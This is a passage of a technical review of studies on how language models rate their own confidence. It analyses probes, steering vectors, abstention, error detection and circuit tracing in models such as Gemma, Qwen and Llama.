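| GPT-4o, plausible | 31% | 2.57 |
| GPT-4o, clearly wrong | 11% | 3.07 |
| GPT-4o, unrelated | 2% | 5.08 |

Gemma's average confidence in the three kinds of GPT-4o answer was 0.31, 0.12 and 0.06, so its ratings were also higher for more plausible answers. A probe trained at the newline after Gemma's own answers also predicted its verdicts on the clearly wrong GPT-4o answers, with an AUROC of 0.84. The stored signal can therefore predict Gemma's verdicts on text it did not write, as expected if the objection is right.

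Gemma usually knew enough to reject GPT-4o's wrong answers, because it had answered most of these questions correctly itself. Its own errors occur where its knowledge fails, so the table does not show that models are worse at judging work because it is their own.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) addresses this problem by deliberately inserting errors. It reports that language models can correct errors in text from outside but often fail to correct errors in their own output. Even to show this difference, a model does not need access to an internal state, because it can usually tell from the text whether it is reading a user's message or its own reply.

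In a stronger test, two models of similar accuracy would each rate both models' answers, with identical wording. If each model's ratings predicted the correctness of its own answers better than the other model's ratings did, then having written an answer would help a model judge it. If the other model's ratings predicted correctness equally well, general knowledge would be enough to explain the ratings.

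### Which errors the model catches

In the main error-detection experiment, Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions without reasoning and rated each answer. It then judged each answer "Y" or "N" in a new prompt, and finally gave a second answer. It accepted 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so it caught about a third of its errors.

The mean log-probability of the answer predicted these verdicts with an AUROC of 0.67, and adding the rating raised this to 0.83. Among the wrong answers alone, log-probability was no better than chance at predicting whether Gemma would catch the error, while the rating reached 0.74. Unlike the regressions on ratings, this comparison depends only on ranking, so a curved relationship between probability and confidence can't explain it. This is the best behavioural evidence against a pure readout of token probability, although it covers only one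 probability measure.

It is weaker evidence that the extra signal concerns truth. Gemma gives the rating and the verdict in response to almost the same question about the same text, so they may share biases as well as knowledge. If Gemma were biased against all its answers about sport, it would give them both low ratings and more "N" verdicts. Kumaran and colleagues controlled for some of this with a regression on word frequencies and the lengths of the question and answer, which predicted the verdicts only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

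The newline activations predicted the verdicts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99 overall and 0.96 among wrong answers. This accuracy is not very surprising, because Gemma produces the verdict only a few tokens later in the same run. It shows that the verdict was largely determined before Gemma processed the request for one.

Gemma's accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second. Kumaran and colleagues argue that under greedy decoding this gain requires a process that weighs the possible answers differently from the one that produced the first answer. But only the first prompt forbade reasoning, and the second answers often included some. That reasoning could account for part of the gain, and the second prompt's different wording might change which of two nearly tied answers the model gives.

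Whether a correction will succeed is harder to predict. On the 856 questions where Gemma changed a wrong first answer, its rating was close to chance at predicting whether the new answer was right (AUROC 0.52), while the newline probe reached 0.61. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the probe reached 0.68, compared with 0.58 for log-probabilities, ratings and verdicts combined. The stored state may therefore contain a little information, missing from the rating, about whether the model can produce a better answer.

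### Deciding whether to answer

Ratings might also be little more than a conversational habit. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* questions whether self-reports from systems trained to sound plausible can be taken at face value, and proposes tasks in which a model must act on its confidence rather than report it. *Causal Evidence* similarly studies when models decline to answer.

The study gave 1,000 multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, in four phases.

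1. The model picked one of four options. The researchers recorded its calibrated token probability and asked for a rating in a separate run.
2. It answered the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.
3. The researchers steered Gemma's activations on 500 of these questions.
4. They told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold.

In the second phase, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. A rise of 0.1 in its calibrated token probability from the first phase lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. In the fourth phase, it weighed its own confidence heavily but was more cautious than its instructions. If $C$ is its confidence in percent, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a threshold of roughly

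$$T_{50} \approx 1.80\,C - 97.6 .$$

At 80% confidence this gives 46%, so GPT-4o often abstained even when its confidence was well above the threshold it was told to use.

Gemma's abstention rate was 28.2% without steering, 66.5% under the strongest low-confidence steering and 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect of steering to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the real ones. But they measured that shift in the same next-token distribution from which Gemma picks its response, and under greedy decoding Gemma abstains exactly when the abstention option is the most probable. The supposed cause is therefore almost the same as the outcome. They also built the steering vector from the difference in confidence between real options and abstention. The experiment shows that the vector controls abstention, but not that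 stated confidence does.

Ratings and calibrated token probability each improved the prediction of abstention in all four models, even when the regression already included the other. The two correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. Kumaran and colleagues take this as support for a partly separate evaluative signal.

A single hidden signal could produce the same pattern. Suppose abstention depends on one internal confidence, and the rating and the token probability are equally noisy measurements of it, with a correlation of 0.35 between them. Either one alone would explain 35% of the variance in the hidden signal, and both together would explain 52%, because averaging two measurements cancels some of the noise. Each would therefore improve the prediction of abstention beyond what the other achieves alone.

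*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) provides a way to test this. The study used four models that answer without reasoning and two multiple-choice datasets. It used linear regression to remove the part of each confidence rating that could be predicted from calibrated token probability. If both measures reflected a single hidden estimate of correctness, the remainder should still predict correctness to some extent. The table gives the median AUROC over the eight combinations of model and dataset.

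| What remains after removing the shared part | Predicting a correct answer | Predicting abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, without token probability | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Token probability, without the rating | 0.69 | 0.63 |

The remaining part of the rating predicts whether the model will later stand by its answer, but not whether the answer is right. This counts against the single-signal explanation and against a pure readout of token probability. It also fits poorly with the idea that ratings contain a better evaluation of the answer. Kumaran interprets stated confidence mainly as the model's readiness to commit to an answer.

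Activations just after the answer fit this interpretation. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe at this position predicted the later decision to answer or abstain with an AUROC of about 0.94, before any mention of abstaining appeared in the context. The corresponding probe for correctness reached only 0.66.

The finding may not extend to every kind of question. In these multiple-choice tests, ratings on the ten-class scale barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.65. On the open trivia questions of the error-detection study, Gemma's ratings did almost as well as log-probability (0.74 against 0.76), so the part of the rating that token probability does not explain may contain more information there about whether an answer is right. Removing the part that token probability explains from those trivia ratings would test this. Four reasoning models also showed the stronger link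 between ratings and abstention, but their ratings separated right from wrong better than token probability did in four of seven comparisons. Token probability is a poor benchmark for such models because the probability of one token at the end of a long chain of reasoning reflects little of the uncertainty in the earlier steps.

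## Whether expected accuracy and stated confidence share a direction

A model's activations might contain better information about whether its answers are right, even when its confidence ratings are poor predictors of this. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) looked for this information in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They then compared the direction that predicts accuracy with the direction that predicts the rating.

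Miao and Ungar used a separate prompt for each quantity. In the first, they asked the model only for a solution. They sampled 50 answers to each question and trained a ridge-regression probe to predict the share that were correct, which is the model's *expected accuracy* on that question. In the second, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could solve the problem, without solving it. They trained a second probe to predict this rating.

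Both probes read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. The rating is therefore a forecast about the question rather than an evaluation of a finished answer, and it does not involve the signal that Gemma stores at the answer-end position.

In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe had an $R^2$ of 0.55 on test questions and the rating probe had an $R^2$ of 0.85. The cosine between their weight vectors was below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar report the same separation in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They conclude that these models contain good information about their own accuracy but do not use it when they write a rating.

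### What a cosine near zero means

In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B, the standard deviation is about 0.017. A cosine below 0.04 is therefore roughly what two unrelated directions would give, and it doesn't suggest that the model specifically keeps the two quantities separate.

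In their error-detection study, Kumaran and colleagues found a similar cosine, 0.007, between a probe trained on Gemma 3 27B's verdicts about its own answers and one trained on how reliably it answered each question over 20 samples. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran found a cosine of −0.01 between a probe for correctness and a probe for the model's later decision to commit to the answer or abstain.

A probe's weights are also a poor guide to how the activations change. Suppose that one coordinate contains expected accuracy plus some noise from the topic, and a second coordinate contains only the topic noise. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first, so it has weights of 1 and −1, although a change in expected accuracy moves only the first coordinate. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's weights a *filter* and the direction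 in which the activations move a *pattern*. With $C$ as the covariance matrix of the activations, the pattern that belongs to weights $w$ is

$$a = C\,w .$$

A probe's filter and pattern can differ a lot in real models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared them for 150 probes. The median cosine between the two was 0.30 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The pattern had almost the same direction as the difference between the two classes' average activations, with a median cosine of 0.99.

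Accuracy and confidence look less clearly separate when their directions are computed as differences between average activations. Miao and Ungar subtracted the average activation for low ratings from the average for high ratings, and did the same for accuracy. The two directions had a cosine of up to 0.26 under the rating-only prompt. Kumaran compared such directions for ratings and for calibrated token probability, which is related to accuracy but distinct from it. The cosines were 0.35 to 0.48 in the relevant layers of Gemma 4 31B and about 0.80 in Gemma 3 27B. Whether the directions look separate therefore depends partly on how a study defines them.

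Even exactly perpendicular probes can give readings that rise and fall together. For two weight vectors $u$ and $v$, the correlation between the readings across questions is

$$\operatorname{Corr}(u \cdot x,\; v \cdot x) = \frac{u^{\top} C\, v}{\sqrt{(u^{\top} C\, u)(v^{\top} C\, v)}}$$

and this can be far from zero when $u \cdot v = 0$. Let one coordinate hold how familiar a question's subject is plus some unrelated detail, and let another hold the same familiarity plus a different detail. A probe that reads only the first coordinate is perpendicular to one that reads only the second. But if familiarity has a variance of 4 and each detail has a variance of 1, the readings have a correlation of 0.8.

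Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this problem and compared whole subspaces. They reduced the activations to 200 dimensions, then found ten directions for each quantity by repeatedly fitting a probe and removing its direction. Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces line up, starting with the closest pair of directions. The average angle was between 76° and 80°, depending on the layer, compared with about 79° for random subspaces of the same size. Random subspaces average less than 90° because two ten-dimensional subspaces of a 200-dimensional space partly line up by chance.

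The closest pair of directions was 57° apart in layer 3 and more than 62° apart in later layers. In random subspaces of this size, the closest pair would be around 65° apart, so any alignment beyond chance is slight. But angles between subspaces, like cosines, ignore how the activations vary.

Two further tests take that variation into account and are better evidence of separation. The highest correlation between any reading from one subspace and any reading from the other was at most 0.40 in every layer, and between 0.23 and 0.36 in most. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the rating probe with 96 to 99% of its $R^2$. Removing the ten rating directions left the accuracy probe with 72 to 96%, so in some layers the accuracy probe relied noticeably on directions that also predict ratings.

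The separation may only restate the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If a model's ratings hardly follow its accuracy, no single direction can predict both well, so good probes for the two must give different predictions. The more informative finding is that the activations predict accuracy fairly well even though the ratings do not follow it. This is less surprising if the accuracy probe relies on the topic or length of a maths problem, which might be enough to predict errors.

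Another reason for caution is that a probe trained on correctness can pick up something else that correlates with it. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on the correctness of Qwen2.5-7B's first answers, then applied it without retraining when a user asked each question again. The probe's score rose for 79 of the 80 questions that the model got wrong both times, so it tracked whether the model persisted with an answer more than whether the answer was correct. The pattern had some support in Llama-3-8B but did not hold on new questions in four other models, and Tran's probe read the answer's tokens rather than the end of the question.

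### Asking for a rating and a solution together

Miao and Ungar also used a joint prompt to request both a rating and a solution. Under this prompt, the cosine between the average-difference directions was negative in every layer and fell to −0.63 at layer 15, whereas it had reached 0.26 at layer 21 under the rating-only prompt.

They call this the *reasoning contamination effect* and propose that solving a problem interferes with judging it. In their account, hard problems cause strong activity along directions that represent effort, and the model treats this activity as a sign of engagement rather than difficulty, so its confidence rises on the problems it is worst at.

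The prompt's wording makes this explanation doubtful. The model is instructed to "First rate your confidence that you can solve it correctly" and then to solve the problem. The activations also come from the end of the prompt, before the model has written a rating or a solution. The written reasoning therefore could not have affected the measured directions or a rating that came before it.

A weaker version of the explanation remains possible. The request for a solution might make the model start working on the problem while it reads the prompt, which might disturb its forecast. But there is also a simpler difference between the prompts. The rating-only prompt ends with "Confidence:", while the joint prompt ends with instructions for formatting the answer, so the last token may hold quite different information.

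The reversal could also reflect which questions got high ratings. If the model rated harder problems higher under the joint prompt, the two average differences would tend to point in opposite directions, whatever the cause. The correlation between ratings and accuracy under that prompt would show whether this happened. Asking for the rating after the solution would test contamination more directly, because the effect should then get stronger.

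Other evidence suggests that models usually rate their confidence better after solving a problem. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked models for ratings before and after they solved each problem. On maths problems, the average ECE of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 0.29 to 0.21, and their average AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.77. Five open models improved less, with ECE falling from 0.33 to 0.28 and AUROC rising from 0.59 to 0.62. Kale requested the ratings separately from the solutions, so asking for both in one prompt could still do harm, but a finished solution in the context does not generally make ratings worse.

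### Steering each rating towards the probe's estimate

If the accuracy probe has information that the rating lacks, it should be possible to use the probe to correct the rating. To do this, Miao and Ungar needed a direction that changes ratings. They gave the model each question with 11 versions of the rating-only prompt, most of which added a note pushing the rating towards a particular range. One note was an instruction to assume that the model was probably wrong and to stay below 20 for most problems. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for ratings under 25 from the average for ratings over 75, and then averaged these differences over questions.

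Comparing ratings of the same question controls for difficulty and topic. They argue that it also controls for the framing of the prompt, but the framing is what separates the high ratings from the low ones. The direction may therefore represent an instruction to write a low number rather than a judgement that the model is likely to fail. This hardly matters for the correction, which only needs the direction to change the rating.

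They steered along this direction at a strength $\alpha$, measured in multiples of the average length of the residual vector at the chosen layer. On MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama's average rating was 18 at $\alpha = -0.75$, 45 without steering, and 86 at $\alpha = +0.75$. A vector made only from MATH problems also changed ratings on general-knowledge questions, and vectors from base models worked in the instruction-tuned versions. The size of the transfer is hard to judge because Llama's average unsteered rating on MMLU was 48.5 in one experiment and 18.7 in the other, so the setups must have differed in more than the vector.

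These are very large interventions. A strength of 0.75 adds a vector three quarters as long as a typical residual vector, while Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's ratings with vectors 6% and 15% as long. The size of the vectors may also explain why steering under the joint prompt reduced the models' accuracy, a drop that Miao and Ungar link to reasoning contamination. They steered while the model generated its response, including the solution, and a vector that large could disrupt problem-solving regardless of what it represents.

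The correction itself has two stages.

1. The accuracy probe reads the end of the solve-only prompt and estimates the model's expected accuracy on the question. A separate set of questions serves to calibrate this estimate, which becomes the target rating $c_q$.
2. On validation questions, the researchers measure the average rating $g(\alpha)$ at each strength from −2 to 2. For a new question, they choose the strength $\alpha_q = g^{-1}(c_q)$ and steer the model under the rating-only prompt.

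If the probe estimates Qwen's expected accuracy on a problem at 30%, for example, a steering strength of about −0.75 would be suitable, since Qwen's average rating on MATH at that strength was 29. The final rating is the average of 50 steered samples. The model solves the problem in a separate run without steering, so the correction can't affect its answer.

| Model, on MATH | ECE before | ECE after | Average error before | Average error after |
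|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 3.7 | 20.2 | 10.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 3.3 | 40.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 10.7 | 36.9 | 11.8 |

All figures are in percentage points. The average error is the typical gap between a question's rating and the share of its samples that are correct. It is a safer measure than ECE, which can be low even when the ratings are uninformative.

The improvement is large, but most of it comes from the probe. The second stage sets the strength so that the rating matches the probe's estimate, which makes the corrected rating roughly that estimate plus some noise. Reporting the estimate directly would probably work at least as well. The experiment shows that researchers can control the rating precisely enough to make it follow the probe's estimate. It is weaker evidence that the model had an estimate of its own accuracy and only failed to report it.

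A direction for stated confidence also appears when no prompt tells the model how confident to be. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters each. Each time a model proposed an answer in its reasoning, they asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 9. They computed the direction by subtracting the average activation for low ratings from the average activation for high ratings. For each model, the directions from five datasets had cosine similarities of at least 0.85 with each other.

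The confidence direction also affected whether the model kept its answer. In Olmo 3 32B, steering towards low confidence raised the probability that the next word would be one like "Wait" or "But" by 36 percentage points and lowered the confidence rating by 3.5 points. Steering towards high confidence lowered that probability by 22 percentage points and raised the rating by 1.2 points. A direction taken from the model's decisions to stop or continue had a similar effect on those words but moved the rating by only about half a point each way. These results fit Kumaran's interpretation of stated confidence as a readiness to commit, and suggest that the confidence direction does more than set the rating.

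### Hedging in the answer's own words

A model can also show how confident it is through its wording, for example by answering "maybe a form" instead of "a form". In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of hedging with semantic entropy, the spread of a model's sampled answers over different meanings. They used Llama-3.1-70B to score how uncertain each answer sounded.

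Across questions, hedging and semantic entropy were only moderately related. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and 0.05 on PopQA, three sets of factual questions. The PopQA figure is partly an artefact of refusals, as Llama refused 43% of those questions. A model that responds "I don't know" in every sample sounds very uncertain but has low semantic entropy because all the samples mean the same thing. Ji and colleagues recognize this effect for refusals in general.

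Ji and colleagues found a direction for hedging by taking the difference in average activations, at the last token of the question, between the questions with the most hedged answers and those with the least. Adding the direction made answers more hesitant in all three of the smaller models they tested, and subtracting it made them more assertive. The direction from TriviaQA also worked on the other two datasets. They conclude that a single linear feature governs hedging, although steering along one direction does not rule out others with the same effect.

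Their correction resembles that of Miao and Ungar, but it uses the spread of meanings as its target instead of accuracy. When a detector flags an answer as a likely hallucination, they steer the model with a strength of

$$\alpha = \operatorname{clip}\bigl(\text{semantic uncertainty} - \text{verbal uncertainty},\; 0,\; \alpha_{\max}\bigr),$$

where both uncertainties are on a common scale and the clip keeps the strength between zero and a maximum. The method can therefore make an answer more hesitant but never more assertive. The table gives averages over the three datasets, as percentages of all questions.

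| Model | Confident wrong answers | Correct answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | 48.5 → 46.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | 45.3 → 43.4 | 7.8 → 21.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | 35.7 → 34.9 | 16.2 → 22.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | 64.1 → 62.9 | 6.1 → 10.1 |

Confident wrong answers fell by about 30% on average, in relative terms. Much of the change came from refusals, especially in Mistral, so the method often replaced a wrong answer with no answer instead of hedging it appropriately.

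Random vectors of the same size also reduced confident wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B. On TriviaQA, the rate fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with random vectors and to 19.0% with the hedging direction, so most of the benefit there did not depend on the direction. The direction mattered more on NQ-Open, where the rate fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random vectors and to 26.2% with the hedging direction.

### Training ratings to match a probe

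Steering requires access to activations every time a model answers. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead trained two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, to write the probe's estimate themselves.

The probe reads the activations between the end of the reasoning and the answer, and was trained on TriviaQA to predict whether the answer would be correct. On questions from another dataset, EntityQuestions, Qwen's confidence ratings had an ECE of 0.529 and an AUROC of 0.812, while the probe had an ECE of 0.014 and an AUROC of 0.913. The higher AUROC shows that the probe also separates correct from incorrect answers better, which can't be explained by a more suitable scale alone.

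*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with the stated probabilities of an 8-billion-parameter model that forecasts events. The probe was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.044 against 0.093 for the stated probabilities, but it was no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.758. A simple rescaling of the stated probabilities might therefore have achieved much the same result.

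To transfer the probe's estimate, Xi and colleagues sampled answers from the reasoning model and replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score. In one example, Qwen wrongly named York as Britain's first European City of Culture and stated a confidence of 85. The probe's score was 66, so the researchers substituted that number in the reasoning and after the answer. They discarded texts whose tone no longer fitted the number, then fine-tuned the base version of the model on the rest.

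| Qwen3-14B, average over three other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Original ratings, rescaled on TriviaQA | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Fine-tuned on unchanged ratings | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Fine-tuned on the share of correct samples | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| Fine-tuned on the probe's score | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Fine-tuned on the probe's average score for the question | 0.099 | 0.785 |

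The probe's score was a better training target than the share of correct samples, which is surprising because that share estimates the model's accuracy on the training questions more accurately. Xi and colleagues suggest that the probe's score contains only what the model's activations already represent, so the model can learn to reproduce it on new questions, whereas the share of correct samples also includes variation that the activations do not represent and the model can only memorize. In support, they found that the probe's ranking of the training examples accounted for most of its advantage, while its numerical values alone gave no improvement on the other datasets.

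*Making LLMs Say What They Know* (2026) applies a similar method to eight instruction-tuned models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It uses LoRA, which trains small additions to a model's weight matrices instead of the whole model. Before training, the models' average confidence ratings were around 95 to 99%, even though probes separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88 in seven of the models. In models with up to 32 billion parameters, the ratings after training recovered 91 to 115% of the probes' ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

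The study describes poor ratings as a routing problem: information about correctness exists but does not reach the position where the model writes its confidence. As evidence, it reports that patching activations at that position transferred confidence in both directions, and that the effect grew almost steadily from layer to layer. Some of this growth is unavoidable, as it was when Kumaran and colleagues patched Gemma's rating position.

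Fine-tuning shows that a model can learn to state what a probe reads from its activations. But training also builds new connections, so this doesn't establish that the original model already computed an estimate and only lacked a way to report it. The model may have had features that predict its errors, such as how obscure a subject is, and learned during fine-tuning to turn them into a rating.

The probe of Xi and colleagues seems to rely heavily on features of this kind. It was much better at distinguishing questions Qwen could answer from those it couldn't than at distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question, where its AUROC was only 0.65. Averaging the probe's scores over all the answers to a question also slightly improved the training target, which suggests that the differences between answers held little useful information. When Qwen gave the same wrong answer to a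 multiple-choice question whatever the order of the options, the probe still estimated, on average, a 67% chance that the answer was right.

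## Components that push stated confidence too high

Zhao and colleagues looked for the components that lead a model to give high confidence ratings to wrong answers. They studied the instruction-tuned models Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on PopQA, NQ-Open and MMLU.

### Tracing a rating back through the network

To measure how strongly a model leaned towards a high rating, Zhao and colleagues took the average logit of a set of high ratings $\mathcal{H}$, such as 80, 85 and 90, and subtracted the average logit of a set of low ratings $\mathcal{L}$, such as 0, 10 and 20:

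$$G = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{H}} z_k \;-\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{k \in \mathcal{L}} z_k$$

They then replaced the wrong answer in the prompt with the true one and measured the gap $G$ again. For example, when the model had answered "architect" to a question about Henry Feilden's occupation, they changed the answer to "politician". They kept only the questions on which the true answer lowered $G$ by more than a threshold. On these questions, the model leans towards a higher rating for its own wrong answer than for the true one.

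Next they traced the difference in $G$ between the two runs. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are the MLP layers and the parts of the attention heads. An edge joins two nodes if the output of one can reach the input of the other through the residual stream. Patching each edge separately would measure its contribution, but there are more than 500,000 edges. *Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients* estimates all the contributions together. It uses gradients, which are the rates at which $G$ changes as the value on each edge changes:

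$$\phi(e) = \left(x_e^{\text{own}} - x_e^{\text{true}}\right) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial G}{\partial x_e}\bigl(x(\gamma)\bigr)\, d\gamma, \qquad x(\gamma) = x^{\text{true}} + \gamma\left(x^{\text{own}} - x^{\text{true}}\right)$$

Here $x_e^{\text{own}}$ is the value on edge $e$ when the prompt contains the model's own answer, and $x_e^{\text{true}}$ is the value when it contains the true answer. As $\gamma$ goes from 0 to 1, the activations move in a straight line from the true-answer run to the own-answer run. The score $\phi(e)$ is the change in the edge's value multiplied by the average sensitivity of $G$ to that edge along the line. In practice, the researchers average the gradient over evenly spaced points on the line.

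Averaging the gradient matters because a component can saturate. Suppose an edge adds $10 \times \min(x, 1)$ to the gap, and $x$ is 0 with the true answer and 4 with the wrong one. The gradient at $x = 4$ is zero, so a method that used only that gradient would give the edge a score of zero. From $x = 0$ to $x = 4$, the gradient is 10 for the first quarter and zero afterwards, which averages 2.5. Multiplying this average by the change of 4 in $x$ gives 10, the edge's actual contribution.

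The scores are estimates, so Zhao and colleagues checked them by intervention. The 3,000 highest-scoring edges, under 0.6% of the total, recovered more than 85% of the signal on their own. Removing them eliminated 74 to 79% of the signal, and the rest presumably passes through other edges. The most important components were mostly MLP layers in the middle and later parts of the network, acting at the position where the model writes its rating. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, nine of the ten highest-ranked components were the same on PopQA and NQ-Open.

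The circuit depends somewhat on the wording of the request. With three other phrasings, such as "How certain are you that it is correct?", six to eight of the top ten components in Qwen2.5-3B stayed the same. The average fall in $G$ varied more, from 3.4 to 10.6.

Both circuits include the last MLP layer, M35 in Qwen and M27 in Llama. The graph has one node per MLP layer, so its scores cannot separate entropy neurons from the other neurons in the same layer. Giving each neuron in the layer its own node would separate them.

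### Lower ratings or better ones

Zhao and colleagues used the ten highest-ranked components to correct the ratings. For each component, they averaged the difference between its output in the two runs to get a vector $v$. While the model was writing its rating, they subtracted a multiple of this vector from the component's output $h$:

$$\hat{h} = h - \alpha v$$

The model had already answered, so its accuracy stayed the same. The table shows ECE before steering and at the best strength they tried.

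| Questions | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 0.492 → 0.111 | 0.570 → 0.020 |
| NQ-Open | 0.551 → 0.103 | 0.507 → 0.088 |
| MMLU | 0.281 → 0.188 | 0.171 → 0.074 |

These are large changes in the written ratings. ECE cannot be smaller than the difference between the average rating and accuracy. Llama got about 20% of the PopQA questions right, so its average rating must have fallen from about 77 to about 20. Uniform scaling of the logits could not cause this drop. It leaves greedy ratings unchanged, and even a flat distribution over the scale from 0 to 99 would only bring the average sampled rating to around 50. The ten components must therefore affect which ratings rank highest.

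It is less clear that the ratings became more informative. A model that gives every answer a rating equal to its accuracy $p$, like the model that wrote 0.7 every time, has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of $p(1-p)$. The next table compares this score with the best Brier score after intervention. The accuracies are calculated from the average ratings and the original ECEs.

| | Accuracy | Brier score after intervention | Brier score of a constant rating |
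|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, PopQA | About 20% | 0.161 | 0.16 |
| Qwen, NQ-Open | 21% | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| Qwen, MMLU | 62.5% | 0.263 | 0.234 |

By this measure, Llama's corrected ratings on PopQA were no better than writing "20" after every answer, and Qwen's on MMLU were worse than a constant rating. Qwen's ratings on NQ-Open scored slightly better than a constant despite remaining miscalibrated, so they must have carried some information. Zhao and colleagues do not report AUROC, which would show directly whether steering helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

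They also found that ECE usually fell until the steering strength reached about 0.5 or 0.6, then rose again. One of their explanations is that stronger steering suppresses useful signals about confidence. A simpler explanation is that steering lowers nearly all the ratings. If a model is right 20% of the time and always writes 90, its ECE is 0.7. Lowering every rating to 20 brings ECE to zero, and lowering them further to 0 raises it to 0.2, even though the ratings never carry information about which answers are right.

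Platt scaling did better than steering without using the model's internals. It fits a logistic curve that converts ratings into probabilities, using answers already marked right or wrong. In the four settings that Zhao and colleagues compared, Platt scaling reached an ECE of 0.008 to 0.036, while the best steering reached 0.020 to 0.103. Platt scaling normally keeps the ranking of the ratings, so ECE can fall a lot without any new information about which answers are right. Zhao and colleagues present their method as a complement to such corrections and don't claim that it calibrates better. The steering results are more useful as evidence that these components control the general level of the ratings.

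### Confidence in the model's own answer

Replacing a model's wrong answer with the true one also changes the wording and removes the answer the model chose. Zhao and colleagues therefore tried other replacements in Qwen2.5-3B on PopQA.

| Replacement for "architect" | Average change in $G$ | Shared top components, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| "politician" (true) | −8.50 | 10 |
| "political leader" (another accepted form) | −8.24 | 9 |
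| "priest" (plausible but wrong) | −7.71 | 10 |
| "board game" (unrelated) | −8.68 | 7 |

All four kinds of replacement narrowed the gap by about the same amount. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit raises confidence in whatever answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is true.

The choice of questions limits this conclusion. The researchers selected questions on which the true answer lowered $G$, and a model presumably can't answer most of these correctly. If Qwen's own answer is that Feilden was an architect, "politician" and "priest" are equally inconsistent with it, and an honest evaluation of each would lower both ratings. A readout of token probability would also lower both, because the model's own answer was probably the most likely one. The result for "board game" is harder to reconcile with a graded evaluation, since Gemma 3 27B rated the unrelated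 answers from GPT-4o lower than the plausible ones.

On some of the excluded questions, the true answer raised the gap. The same method found a different circuit for these questions, with more attention heads and no overlap between its top ten components and the original top ten. Qwen's ratings can therefore reflect whether an answer is true, at least on questions where the model identifies the right answer. How much they do so overall depends on how common each kind of question is.

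Zhao and colleagues also compared the circuit with the one that retrieves the factual answer. They contrast the difference between the two with Teplica and colleagues' finding that recall and uncertainty share circuits. The Jaccard index of the two top-ten lists was 0.18, which means that they shared three of their 17 distinct components. Two random sets of ten from Qwen2.5-3B's 612 attention heads and MLP layers would share 0.16 components on average, so the circuits overlap more than expected by chance. Some difference is also inevitable, because one circuit produces the answer's words and the other produces a number. A signal from factual recall could still be an input to the rating.

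### Ratings that hardly depend on the answer

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, go further and argue that ratings are nearly independent of the answer. They sampled up to 30 answers per TriviaQA question from Gemma-2-9B and from Llama-3.1-8B, removed duplicates, and recorded the model's probability for each possible rating after each answer. For MMLU and LogiQA, a set of logic questions, they used the four listed options. They compared the distributions $P$ and $Q$ for every pair of answers to the same question using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

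$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

This divergence is zero for identical distributions and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for distributions that do not overlap. The values clustered near zero, with a long tail of larger ones. Seo and colleagues treat distributions as similar if their divergence is at most 0.1, which is a generous limit. If a model gives the top rating a probability of 90% after "form" and 55% after "burrow", and puts the rest on one other rating, the divergence is only 0.08.

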